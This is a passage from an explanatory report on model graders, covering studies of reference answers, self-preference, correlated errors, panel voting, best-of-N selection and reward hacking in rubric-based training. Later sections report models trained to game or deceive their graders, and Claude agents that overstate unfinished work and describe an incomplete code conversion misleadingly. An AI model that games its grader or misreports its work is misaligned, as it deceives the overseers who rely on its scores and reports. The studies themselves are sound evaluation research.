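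Yeadon and colleagues found that extra material could bring models' essay marks closer to human marks, but not their rankings of the essays. They used 55 scripts of five short essays each, with marks from five people. Guidance on the content hardly changed the models' average error (13.4 marks out of 100 without it, 12.9 with it) and made one model, Grok 4.1, considerably worse. Adding example essays with their marks cut the error to 3.2, less than the typical gap of 6.8 between two human markers. But the rank correlation with the human marks stayed near zero in every condition, because the models had learned roughly what mark an essay usually gets and still could not tell the better essays from the worse. The human markers barely agreed on the ranking either, with an average correlation of 0.05, so we cannot tell from this test whether the models were misjudging the essays.

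The models in that study had to grade without reasoning first, so the physics results may understate what they can do.

A rubric can show the grader how many marks each part is worth, which a sample solution does not. In *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), 27 models graded German law exams on the usual scale of 0 to 18 with a rubric, a sample solution, both or neither. The table shows their agreement with the course instructor on 16 public-law scripts, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones.

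| Grader | Neither | Rubric | Sample solution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Al Zubaer and colleagues conclude that the rubric helps more than the solution on average. The advantage is clear for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but small across all 27 models, which average 0.39 with the rubric and 0.36 with the solution. The rubric helped more than the solution for only 15 models, and GPT-5.1 did best with neither.

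The instructor had also used the same rubric to set the grades, so a model given the rubric had the method used to calculate the grades it was trying to match. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 also gained more from a rubric than from the solution on 71 criminal-law scripts (0.56 against 0.39), and the graders of those scripts had worked from a sample solution. Even with both the rubric and the solution, its agreement on those scripts was only 0.60. The students had months to write them, and their answers were about four times as long and varied more in approach.

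When many different answers are acceptable, giving a grader a single reference answer can make its grading worse, even if the reference is correct. In a test on news summaries, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* found that access to the article made a grader's complaints more precise, but adding a good reference summary removed 82% of that gain. This suggests that a grader judging a memo with a recommendation should have the correct staff cost and the council's criteria, but not the "ideal" memo.

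### When the reference answer is wrong

All of this assumes that the reference is right. Chandra and colleagues at first thought that their best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had failed several more problems than it had. When they went back to the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answers proved right in every such case. The disagreement led them to look. If an expert and the agent had made the same mistake, nobody would have had a reason to check.

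*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on a much larger scale. Physicists reviewed 308 apparent errors by AI models on six physics benchmarks. The question or its reference answer was at fault in 194 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in 95, and the model had made a mistake in only 19. Many of the grader errors came from programs that compare formulas by fixed rules. One gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

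The physicists concentrated on cases that had gone wrong, so these figures do not mean that 63% of the benchmarks' questions are faulty. The share also depends on how good the author is. Suppose that 5 of 100 reference answers are wrong, and that an author's mistakes are unrelated to them. If the author gets 20 questions wrong, a comparison with the references will mark about 24 answers wrong, and 20 of those will actually be wrong. If a stronger author gets only 2 wrong, the comparison will mark about 7 wrong, but 5 of those will be right. Reference answers that were good enough for testing weak models can therefore produce mostly false failures when used to test strong ones.

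A slightly wrong reference can also be worse than none. For the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues had people introduce an error into each expert answer. The graders' average kappa was 0.21 with these references, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.50 when the reference answered an unrelated question. Graders sometimes detected the error and rejected the reference, but not often enough to offset the harm. Such errors are common in practice. Of 40 reference answers GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

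### What tools can settle

Tools can also help a grader. If it can run code, it no longer has to do arithmetic from memory, and if it can search, it may find the source the author used or should have used. The grader still has to solve the problem, but these tools make its solution more dependable.

In the perovskite study, Claude accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the system that queried the database when it saw only the question and the answer. This fell to 26.0% when it could also read the queries and their results. It caught, for example, a query that calculated a mean where the question asked for a median, and one that counted tin–lead cells as lead-free. With the reference answer, it accepted 0.8%. The grader could not query the database itself in any of the three conditions, though this would be a more realistic test of a grader with tools. It might have caught many of the remaining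 errors that way, but it could also have written the same faulty filter as the system it was grading.

An answer can be wrong even when every calculation in it is correct. Ansari and colleagues describe a question that asks for the sum of three numbers. On each of four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol found all three (48, 16 and 128) but then added their reciprocals. A program would have confirmed the addition, so the grader has to compare the result with what the question asked for to see the mistake.

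In other cases the question itself is ambiguous. Another problem in their review is to find the energy of a magnetic system, but it doesn't specify which of two standard conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. Chandra and colleagues had converted their answers to plain numbers to avoid needing a model grader, but they still found two problems with unspecified conventions and had to accept more than one answer for each. The library memo has the same difficulty, since a program can do the multiplication but someone has to decide how many Sundays the council meant.

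Formal proof provides the most conclusive check, but it also depends on an earlier decision about what to prove. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement its author typed in, but a reader has to judge whether that statement means what the mathematician intended and whether it was worth proving.

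## Graders that share the author's preferences and mistakes

A proof checker such as Lean gives the same verdict whoever wrote the proof, but a model grader's verdict may depend on the author. The proposal's third premise is that the grader's mistakes are sufficiently independent of the author's. This premise can fail because the grader's taste leads it to overrate its own work (self-preference) or work by a related model from the same developer (family preference). It can also fail because the grader and author tend to make mistakes on the same things (correlated errors).

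A grader may pass a bad memo because it is biased towards its own work or because it shares the author's mistake. Hiding the author's name might cure the bias, but it wouldn't correct a shared misunderstanding, such as how many Sundays there are in a year.

### A preference that may be deserved

A model may prefer its own work because that work is better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst without being told who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other seven graders also ranked them highly. The table compares the average place each grader gave its own answers with the average place the others gave them, calculated from the paper's win rates and differences.

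| Grader | Competing answers ranked below its own | Average place it gave its own answer | Average place the other seven gave it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

All eight graders ranked their own answers higher than the other graders did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. This was true even of Qwen3.8, which usually ranked its own answers near the bottom. These differences are not a fair way to compare how biased the graders are, because answers that already rank high have less room to rise. The outside panel ranked Claude's answer about second, so Claude could raise it by only about one place, and it raised it by nearly that much.

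Comparing a grader with an outside panel controls for the answer's quality, because both rank the same text, but it cannot show which of them is right. A model's answer naturally agrees with the model's own medical views, and if those views are correct, the model has good reason to rank that answer highly when it grades. Doctors had not finished their blind review of the answers when the paper appeared.

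Comparing the scores a grader gives its own model family with those it gives other families can be a badly misleading test of bias, as Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Judges Matters*. They had models from four open families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare pairs of answers from the same families, though no model graded its own answers. The Qwen and Yi graders each favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points, relative to the other three graders. Qwen answers received 62.0% of the available points from the Qwen grader, counting a tie as half, and 54.4% from the other three. Yi answers received 49.7% from the Yi grader and 42.1% from the other three. But the Qwen grader gave other families' answers 46.0% on average and the Yi grader gave them 50.1%, so looking only at each grader's own scores would make Qwen seem heavily biased and Yi perfectly fair.

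The corrected figure ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families and averaged 6.7. When Awuni and colleagues added two people's verdicts to the analysis as an independent measure of quality, the effect did not shrink. This is reassuring but not decisive, because the two people agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons.

### Work that is known to be wrong

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested graders against known correct answers. They used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a piece of writing contains no commas or whether code passes a hidden test. They took only the criteria that a piece of work had failed and counted how often each grader marked them as met. A grader's false-pass rate for its own work, divided by its rate for unrelated models' work, should be 1 if it has no self-preference.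 The table also includes HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, where a majority vote of five models served as the correct answer.

| Grader | Writing instructions | Code tests | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

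GPT-5's ratio of 20 is large, but it doesn't show how many bad programs got through. It could mean 20% against 1%, or 2% against 0.1%. Overall, GPT-5 was right on 97% of the code tests. Its ratio for writing instructions is too uncertain to distinguish from 1. Llama 4 Maverick graded its own medical answers more harshly than other models' answers, so the bias is not universal.

Part of the effect on code may arise because models that program well make subtle mistakes that any grader would miss. Pombal and colleagues therefore sorted the programs by how often all twelve graders misjudged them. GPT-5's self-preference ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in every group that contained its failures, but gpt-oss-120B's fell to 1.13 in the group that was hardest to judge, which is compatible with no self-preference in that group.

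On HealthBench, GPT-5 inflated its own score by more than 4 points out of 100 relative to how it graded other models, and the small model Gemma 3 4B inflated its own by nearly 11. Frontier models' scores often differ by less than that. Self-preference was considerably stronger when graders chose between two works than when they used a yes-or-no rubric.

A false pass may also come from a repeated mistake rather than favouritism. If GPT-5 misread a programming problem when it wrote the code, it may well misread it again when grading. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) had already found that graders mostly favoured their own wrong answers on questions they could not do, much as graders without a reference struggled with the accounting questions.

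Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a control for this. They asked a grader to choose between its own wrong answer to a question and a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a general-knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 62% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time, so authorship could account for only about 19 of the 62 points. On news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's.

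The paper's main finding is that a grader's general difficulty with the question accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference. That figure averages percentage reductions across many combinations of model and task, including some where the preference reversed, which counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Some graders' bias fell by less than the average. For Llama 3.3 70B on the general-knowledge test, the reduction was 64%. The result still means that most older estimates of self-preference were much too high.

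### Names, labels and familiar prose

Hiding the author's name, the simplest remedy for self-preference, would have achieved almost nothing in the medical study. When Ansari and colleagues named the model behind each answer on 200 of the questions, self-preference fell only slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Removing the five grading criteria also made little difference (1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions), so the graders were evidently responding to something in the answers.

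*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* seems at first to contradict this, because it found no reliable self-preference. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, then graded their own and one another's choices. The models wrote no prose, so graders couldn't recognize a model by its style. Seven of the ten gave their own choices higher average scores, but the advantage was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's choices and the strictness of each grader. That figure excludes two graders that gave nearly everything the same few scores. Including them raised it to 0.18, but a further analysis that let the degree of bias vary by grader also found no reliable self-preference.

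The researchers then paired selections that a grader had scored almost equally and attached labels, some of them false. Calling a selection "your own" rather than the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points, regardless of who had actually made it. All ten graders gave higher scores under the "own" label. For six of them, that label raised scores above the unlabelled level and the other label lowered scores below it.

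The labels also shifted scores for research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in one style. Proposals labelled as the grader's own scored 0.20 points out of 10 higher overall but 0.12 lower for feasibility, so the label doesn't simply make a grader more generous.

These results may differ because a grader told that the work is "your own" knows it is the author, while a grader told that the work is by "GPT-5.6 Sol" knows this only if it recognizes the name as its own. The medical answers also gave graders plenty of prose to react to, while the story selections had none. A builder should leave out any statement that the work is the grader's own, especially where a model revises and scores its own drafts, but should not expect hiding the author to make the grader neutral.

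Familiarity is the best-supported explanation for what remains. Awuni and colleagues found that graders assigned roughly twice the probability to each word when an answer came from their own model family. Controlling for this shrank the family effect by 61%. This is a correlation, and answers to which a grader assigns high probability may also make points it would rate as correct.

The story experiment's researchers doubt the familiarity explanation, because each model's selections had a recognisable pattern, yet the model did not rate them higher than other models' selections. But every selection used the same stock sentences, which removed the familiar wording that might have caused the effect. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) proposed self-recognition as the cause, reporting that models which were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more.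 Pombal and colleagues also found a link with recognition, but only a weak one with predictability, so the cause is still unsettled.

### Mistakes that models share

A council could avoid self-preference by choosing a grader from a different company. It would still need that grader to make different mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a variant of Cohen's kappa to measure how similar two models' mistakes are. The formula is the same, but the expected agreement is how often the two models would agree, given their accuracy, if their mistakes were unrelated.

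If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, by chance they would both be right on 64% of the questions and both be wrong on 4%. They would pick the same wrong option in a third of the cases where both are wrong, so they would agree on about 65% of all questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. The full version of this measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

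Nine graders then marked 39 models' written answers without a reference. Every grader gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made mistakes more like one another's. The study cannot prove that similarity caused the generous marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its ability.

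*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in a larger collection of models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from different companies could also share errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

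The 60% covers only questions that the author and the grader both get wrong, so the false-pass rate also depends on how often the grader is wrong when the author is. Suppose the grader would get half of those questions wrong too. If its wrong answer matches the author's 60% of the time, it will accept about 30% of the author's wrong answers, compared with about 17% if the two matched only by chance. When their wrong answers differ, the grader is right to reject the author's answer, but it does so because it believes a different wrong one.

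Some of these shared errors may be right answers marked wrong, since two good models will both give the right answer when the answer key is wrong. As with the physics benchmarks, wrong answer keys matter more as models improve, so they might explain part of the trend. Some wrong options are also tempting to anyone, and on those questions random guessing is too low a baseline for how often two models would choose the same wrong answer.

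### What a panel adds

The usual remedy is to ask several models and take a majority vote. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Suppose three graders are each right 80% of the time and the majority verdict decides. If their errors are independent, the panel is right about 90% of the time and makes about half as many mistakes as one grader. If they always err on the same work, the panel is right 80% of the time, no better than one grader. If they all give the same verdict on half the work and err independently on the rest, the panel is right about 85% of the time.

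Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real panels fall. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of short statements were related, for example whether one followed from the other, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people per item. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation between the graders' errors, *r*, into a number of independent votes:

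effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

On the main test, the correlation between graders (*r*) was 0.391, so the nine graders counted as only 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more graders could never raise the total above about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single grader's 71.8%, while independent graders of the same ability would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

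Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and a grader that sides with a large minority has not made an ordinary mistake. However, differences in difficulty explained little of the shortfall, and the count stayed near two votes in a separate test where graders chose the better answer.

A panel of models can do better or worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others outvoted it too often. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check labels for online shopping, a panel of 21 grader configurations was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed each configuration alone.

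A council with no checked examples can't tell which grader is best, but using a panel keeps it from relying only on the worst one. The panel is more useful if its members come from different model families, because their errors overlap less. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, three graders are worth about 1.5 independent votes if they come from the same family and 1.8 if they come from different ones.

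Where possible, the panel of graders should exclude models from the same family as the model that wrote the work. Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of models from five families reduced self-preference but did not remove it. In Awuni and colleagues' data, the choice of panel changed 18.5% of results compared with a panel that gave every family equal weight.

### Replacing the grader, or adding a debate

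Waiting for a larger or newer model may not produce a better grader. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax on four sets of human judgments. The only clear improvement came between the smallest Qwen3 and the next size up, and only on two of the four sets. No grader came first on all four. A team that replaces its grader should have the old and new ones mark the same sample of work. Otherwise it cannot tell whether higher scores mean better work or a more lenient grader.

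The same study asked one model for several verdicts and took a vote. For the smallest Qwen3, accuracy rose from 46.3% with one verdict to 48.2% with five. This small gain is weak evidence of shared errors, because voting should not help a grader that is wrong more often than right. The repeated votes taken together are better evidence. The researchers' predictions for one of the sets were typically off by 7.8 percentage points assuming independent errors, but by only 0.8 points using the measured correlation, which reached 0.97 for some Qwen3 graders. By the effective-votes formula, five verdicts at that correlation are worth barely more than one.

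Debate looked more promising. Two models gave verdicts and then answered each other's arguments for up to three rounds. When the second-smallest Qwen3 debated with the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 24 points between the first round and the last, to 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0% on the same test, so the debate was no better than using GLM-5.1 by itself. Pairs of similar ability gained between 0.5 and 5 points. Even these gains are uncertain, because the software recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't log how often this happened.

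### Agreement among graders and agreement with people

Model graders can agree with one another without judging as people would. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested this on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each rated by three people and five models. For the acceptability of the language, the models' ratings correlated 0.36 with one another, as did the people's, but the correlation between models and people was only 0.21, or 58% of the correlation among people. That share was 66% for invented claims and 88% for whether an answer met the task's checkable requirements.

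The models evidently shared a standard of good language that differed from the people's. Favouritism does not explain this difference. In a related set of health questions, Mukherjee and colleagues found that graders treated answers from their own model family the same as those from other families.

They also calculated what happens when the models' ratings are averaged. The next table converts their results into correlations with the average rating of two people.

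| Criterion | One model | Five models averaged | One other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the task's requirements | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Acceptable language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| No invented claims | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Five models' pooled ratings predicted people's ratings better than another person's did on the checkable criterion, but worse on the other two. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that adding more models of the same kind would never quite close that gap. The gap is smaller than it appears from their percentages, because averaging removes much of the noise in the models' ratings. But this compares five pooled models with one person, and pooling several people's ratings would remove noise too.

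## What happens when work is produced to satisfy the grader

Most tests so far used work whose authors did not expect a model to grade it. The proposal's fourth premise is that the model's reading stays valid once authors know about it.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. It comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". If work is produced to satisfy a model grader, the pattern of better work getting higher scores may collapse too.

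Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a grader's score as a sum:

score = quality + bias + noise

Bias is anything other than quality that the grader consistently rewards, such as length in some early graders. Noise is the part of the score that varies by chance. An author can raise the score through quality, bias or noise. Wang and colleagues call it "reward hacking" when the bias part keeps rising while quality stays flat or falls. An author who corrects the staff cost to raise the score is also trying to satisfy the grader, but this is fine because the correction improves the work.

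The incentive to score well can affect scores in three ways. People may change how they work when they know what will judge them. An author may produce many versions and submit the one that scores best. If the author is a model, a developer may train it on the grader's scores. Some authors will also try to manipulate the grader outright, and anyone who makes money or publication depend on its scores should plan for that.

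### People who expect an AI grader

*When an AI Judges Your Work* reports an experiment by David Almog, Lucas Lippman and Daniel Martin on the first route. In November 2024 they paid 208 people in the United States to write captions for 20 pictures of daily life. They told everyone that captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate, and that each caption in the top 30% for its picture would earn an extra dollar. They told about half the participants, chosen at random, that ChatGPT would mark the captions, and told the rest that a person would. Neither group knew about the other. GPT-4o and three graduate students then marked all the captions.

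| | Expected a person | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o's average mark out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Students' average mark out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote more in less time and pasted text twice as often, which suggests that they used outside tools, including chatbots, more. The effect on quality is less clear. Almog, Lippman and Martin conclude that it fell, because among captions of the same length, both GPT-4o and the students gave the ChatGPT group lower marks, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation. But the choice of grader also changed how much people wrote, so adjusting for length loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides. Without the adjustment,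 the students slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT.

The students preferred the human markers because those markers gave higher marks to captions with pasted text. They did so even though "effortful" was one of the three criteria and these captions took people about a third as long as the others.

Participants also seem to have misjudged how length would affect their marks. They kept captions short for a human marker, perhaps expecting a person to value concision, but an extra 100 characters was worth about one point from the students and only half a point from GPT-4o. Participants saw no marks while working, so they couldn't learn from them as an employee who gets a score every week could. Employers may accept such side effects because grading every caption cost $11.67 with the model and $6,480 with the students.

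### Submitting the draft that scores best

The second route is to produce several drafts and submit the one that scores highest, which requires no knowledge of what the grader likes. Suppose that every draft of the library memo deserves a 6 and that the grader gives it 5, 6 or 7 with equal probability. A single draft averages 6, the higher-scoring of two averages 6.4, and the highest-scoring of ten averages almost 7, even though the memo submitted is no better.

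Real drafts differ in quality, so picking the highest-scoring draft helps somewhat. The next table assumes drafts have an average quality of 6, and both quality and the grader's errors follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

| Drafts produced | Average score of the top scorer | Its average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| 16 | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 7.8 |

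A draft can come first because it is good or because the grader overrates it, and the winner is usually a bit of both. Here half of the apparent improvement is error. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general formula for how much the grader overrates the winner:

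overestimate = √(*V*(1 − *λ*)) × *m*

*V* is the variance of the grader's errors, *λ* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality, and *m* is the average value of the largest of *N* draws from a standard bell curve. With 16 drafts, *m* is about 1.77, so the overestimate is √(1 × 0.5) × 1.77, or 1.25 points.

Selection therefore makes scores hard to compare between authors. A colleague who writes one memo of quality 7.5 will score about 7.5, which is usually lower than the score of someone who generated 16 drafts and selected one of quality 7.2. With AI, the other 15 drafts take almost no effort to produce.

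Grading the winner again gives a more accurate score, but it removes only the errors that change from run to run. If the grader always overrates confident recommendations, a confident winner will keep its advantage. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) had a model propose rewrites and picked the best using 16 test items. On items not used to pick it, the winner kept between 1% and 51% of its measured lead over the other candidates.

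Generating more drafts also stops helping after a while. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) considers a grader that only accepts or rejects, and an author who submits one of the accepted drafts at random. Suppose that one draft in ten is correct and that the grader accepts 90% of correct drafts and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 drafts, it will accept about 9 correct ones and 9 wrong ones, so the submitted draft has at most a 50% chance of being correct, however many drafts the author generates. To raise that limit, the grader would have to accept a smaller share of the wrong drafts.

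A grader's overall record may not show how well it chooses among drafts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four answers with true values of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 that all tie for the grader's top score. Picking one at random yields an average value of 0.74. If the same grader can tell good answers from bad ones on other questions, its scores may still correlate fairly well with quality over the whole set. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that graders were less accurate when picking the sound piece of work from a group with four to seven flawed ones than when comparing it with one flawed piece at a time.

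*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested selection on programming problems with 16 candidate solutions each, using hidden tests to check which solutions worked. Even without any training, picking the solution the grader scored highest widened the gap between the grader's scores and actual correctness. Having the grader commit to its own solution first helped, except with the smallest grader, which couldn't solve the problems. This agrees with the earlier finding that a grader's own answer is a useful reference only if it is right.

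### A code grader with a taste in style

Authors might also add whatever they think will raise the grader's score. Faros AI's *The effort halo* tests this for code. Faros sells a product that uses a model grader to compare AI coding systems, so it was auditing its own tool. The grader scores each proposed change to a program from 0 to 1 against a rubric. It does not run the code or receive the name of the model that wrote it.

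Faros compared the grader's average scores for different models' code changes, using only changes that failed every test for their task. A model that solved 16% of the tasks averaged 0.86 on these failed changes, which was higher than the average for a model that solved 33%. Faros calls this an "effort halo" because the grader gave extra credit to broken code that was structured like a thorough engineer's work.

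The models that the grader overrated tended to write more comments, more logging (lines that record what a program is doing) and more error handling. Faros then added these features to failed code while leaving the faulty logic alone:

| Change to the failed code | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|
| Neutral comments added | −0.009 |
| Comments claiming that the code was correct and complete | +0.003 |
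| Original comments removed | −0.006 |
| Logging, error handling and comments added, in Python | −0.05 |
| The same, in TypeScript and JavaScript | −0.07 |
| The same, in Go | −0.03 |

None of the changes to comments had a statistically detectable effect, and the larger additions lowered scores because the grader penalized them as outside the scope of the task. So the features that correlated with overrating had not caused it. The correlation was weak evidence anyway, because it came from only seven models.

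Faros concludes, by elimination, that the grader responds to the overall way a system organises code. As evidence, it cites failed code from one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the grader scored 0.68 on average under one coding harness (the software that lets a model read and edit files) and 0.47 under another. But the harness may also affect how close a failed attempt comes to working, so some of that difference could be deserved.

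The bias matters mainly when two scores are close. Faros now treats scores less than 0.07 apart as ties, a gap that corresponds to about ten percentage points in the share of tasks solved. Faros found the bias hard to exploit, which is reassuring about an author who adds a few features without checking their effect on the score. It did not test an author who could see the score and keep revising.

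### Models trained on a grader's scores

Training applies much more pressure than either of the other routes. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and the training program makes the model slightly more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. Developers repeat this for hundreds of steps. The model can end up exploiting the grader's biases even if no one knows what they are.

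Wang and colleagues showed this by deliberately biasing the scores used in training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on scores from a larger one, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They tried four features on each of two sets of tasks, and in six of the eight runs the model learned to get the bonus. Its total score then kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

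Rewarding self-praise did the most damage. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with no planted bias and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. On the other set of tasks, the self-praising model became worse at following instructions (23.7 against 33.3 without the bonus) but did slightly better on a general test that another model graded (10.5 against 8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that its new habits also suited that grader.

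The model exploited a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. This is worrying because such features are the hardest for a reader to recognise as tricks.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how much a better grader reduces reward hacking. They trained a model to answer medical and science questions, using rubric scores from either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120B). Three frontier models then checked the rubric criteria that the training grader newly marked as satisfied. In the medical run with the weak grader, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

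Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. The most common was passing a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. For example, a grader might accept that a memo "gives the staff cost and shows the working" when it gives only the cost.

A strong grader did not make up for what the rubric left out. After the medical run with the strong grader, the three frontier models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

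Mahmoud and colleagues found a likely reason in the rubrics, where 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to penalties for errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good memo should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The evidence is a correlation, and the judges in both comparisons were models. But the council's rubric for the library memo has the same fault. All three criteria require something to be present, and an author could satisfy them with an invented visitor count.

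Varying the criteria helps a little. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removed a random part of each rubric at every training step, which raised the scores that a stronger grader gave on new tasks by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another.

Testing a grader on ordinary work doesn't show how well it will judge work produced to satisfy it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained several graders to imitate gpt-oss-120B. Some reasoned before scoring and others gave only a score, but after training the two kinds agreed with gpt-oss-120B about equally well. The researchers then used the graders' scores to train other models. Models trained with the graders that did not reason got ever higher scores from those graders but lower scores from gpt-oss-120B.

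Models trained on the reasoning graders got very high scores from gpt-oss-120B, but when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the models had learned to deceive it. One of them, the small Llama 3.1 8B, used the same approach on a public creative-writing test graded by GPT-4.1, where it beat the baseline model about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger models. Using a second grader therefore did not protect against this deception, though both graders came from OpenAI.

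### Agents that oversell unfinished work

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks similar training has already affected the models people use. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, he describes working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as agents on long, difficult projects. They often stopped early and reported success, with a long list of what they had done and little about what they had skipped. They tended to skip the harder parts whose absence was not obvious.

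In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. In its summary, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

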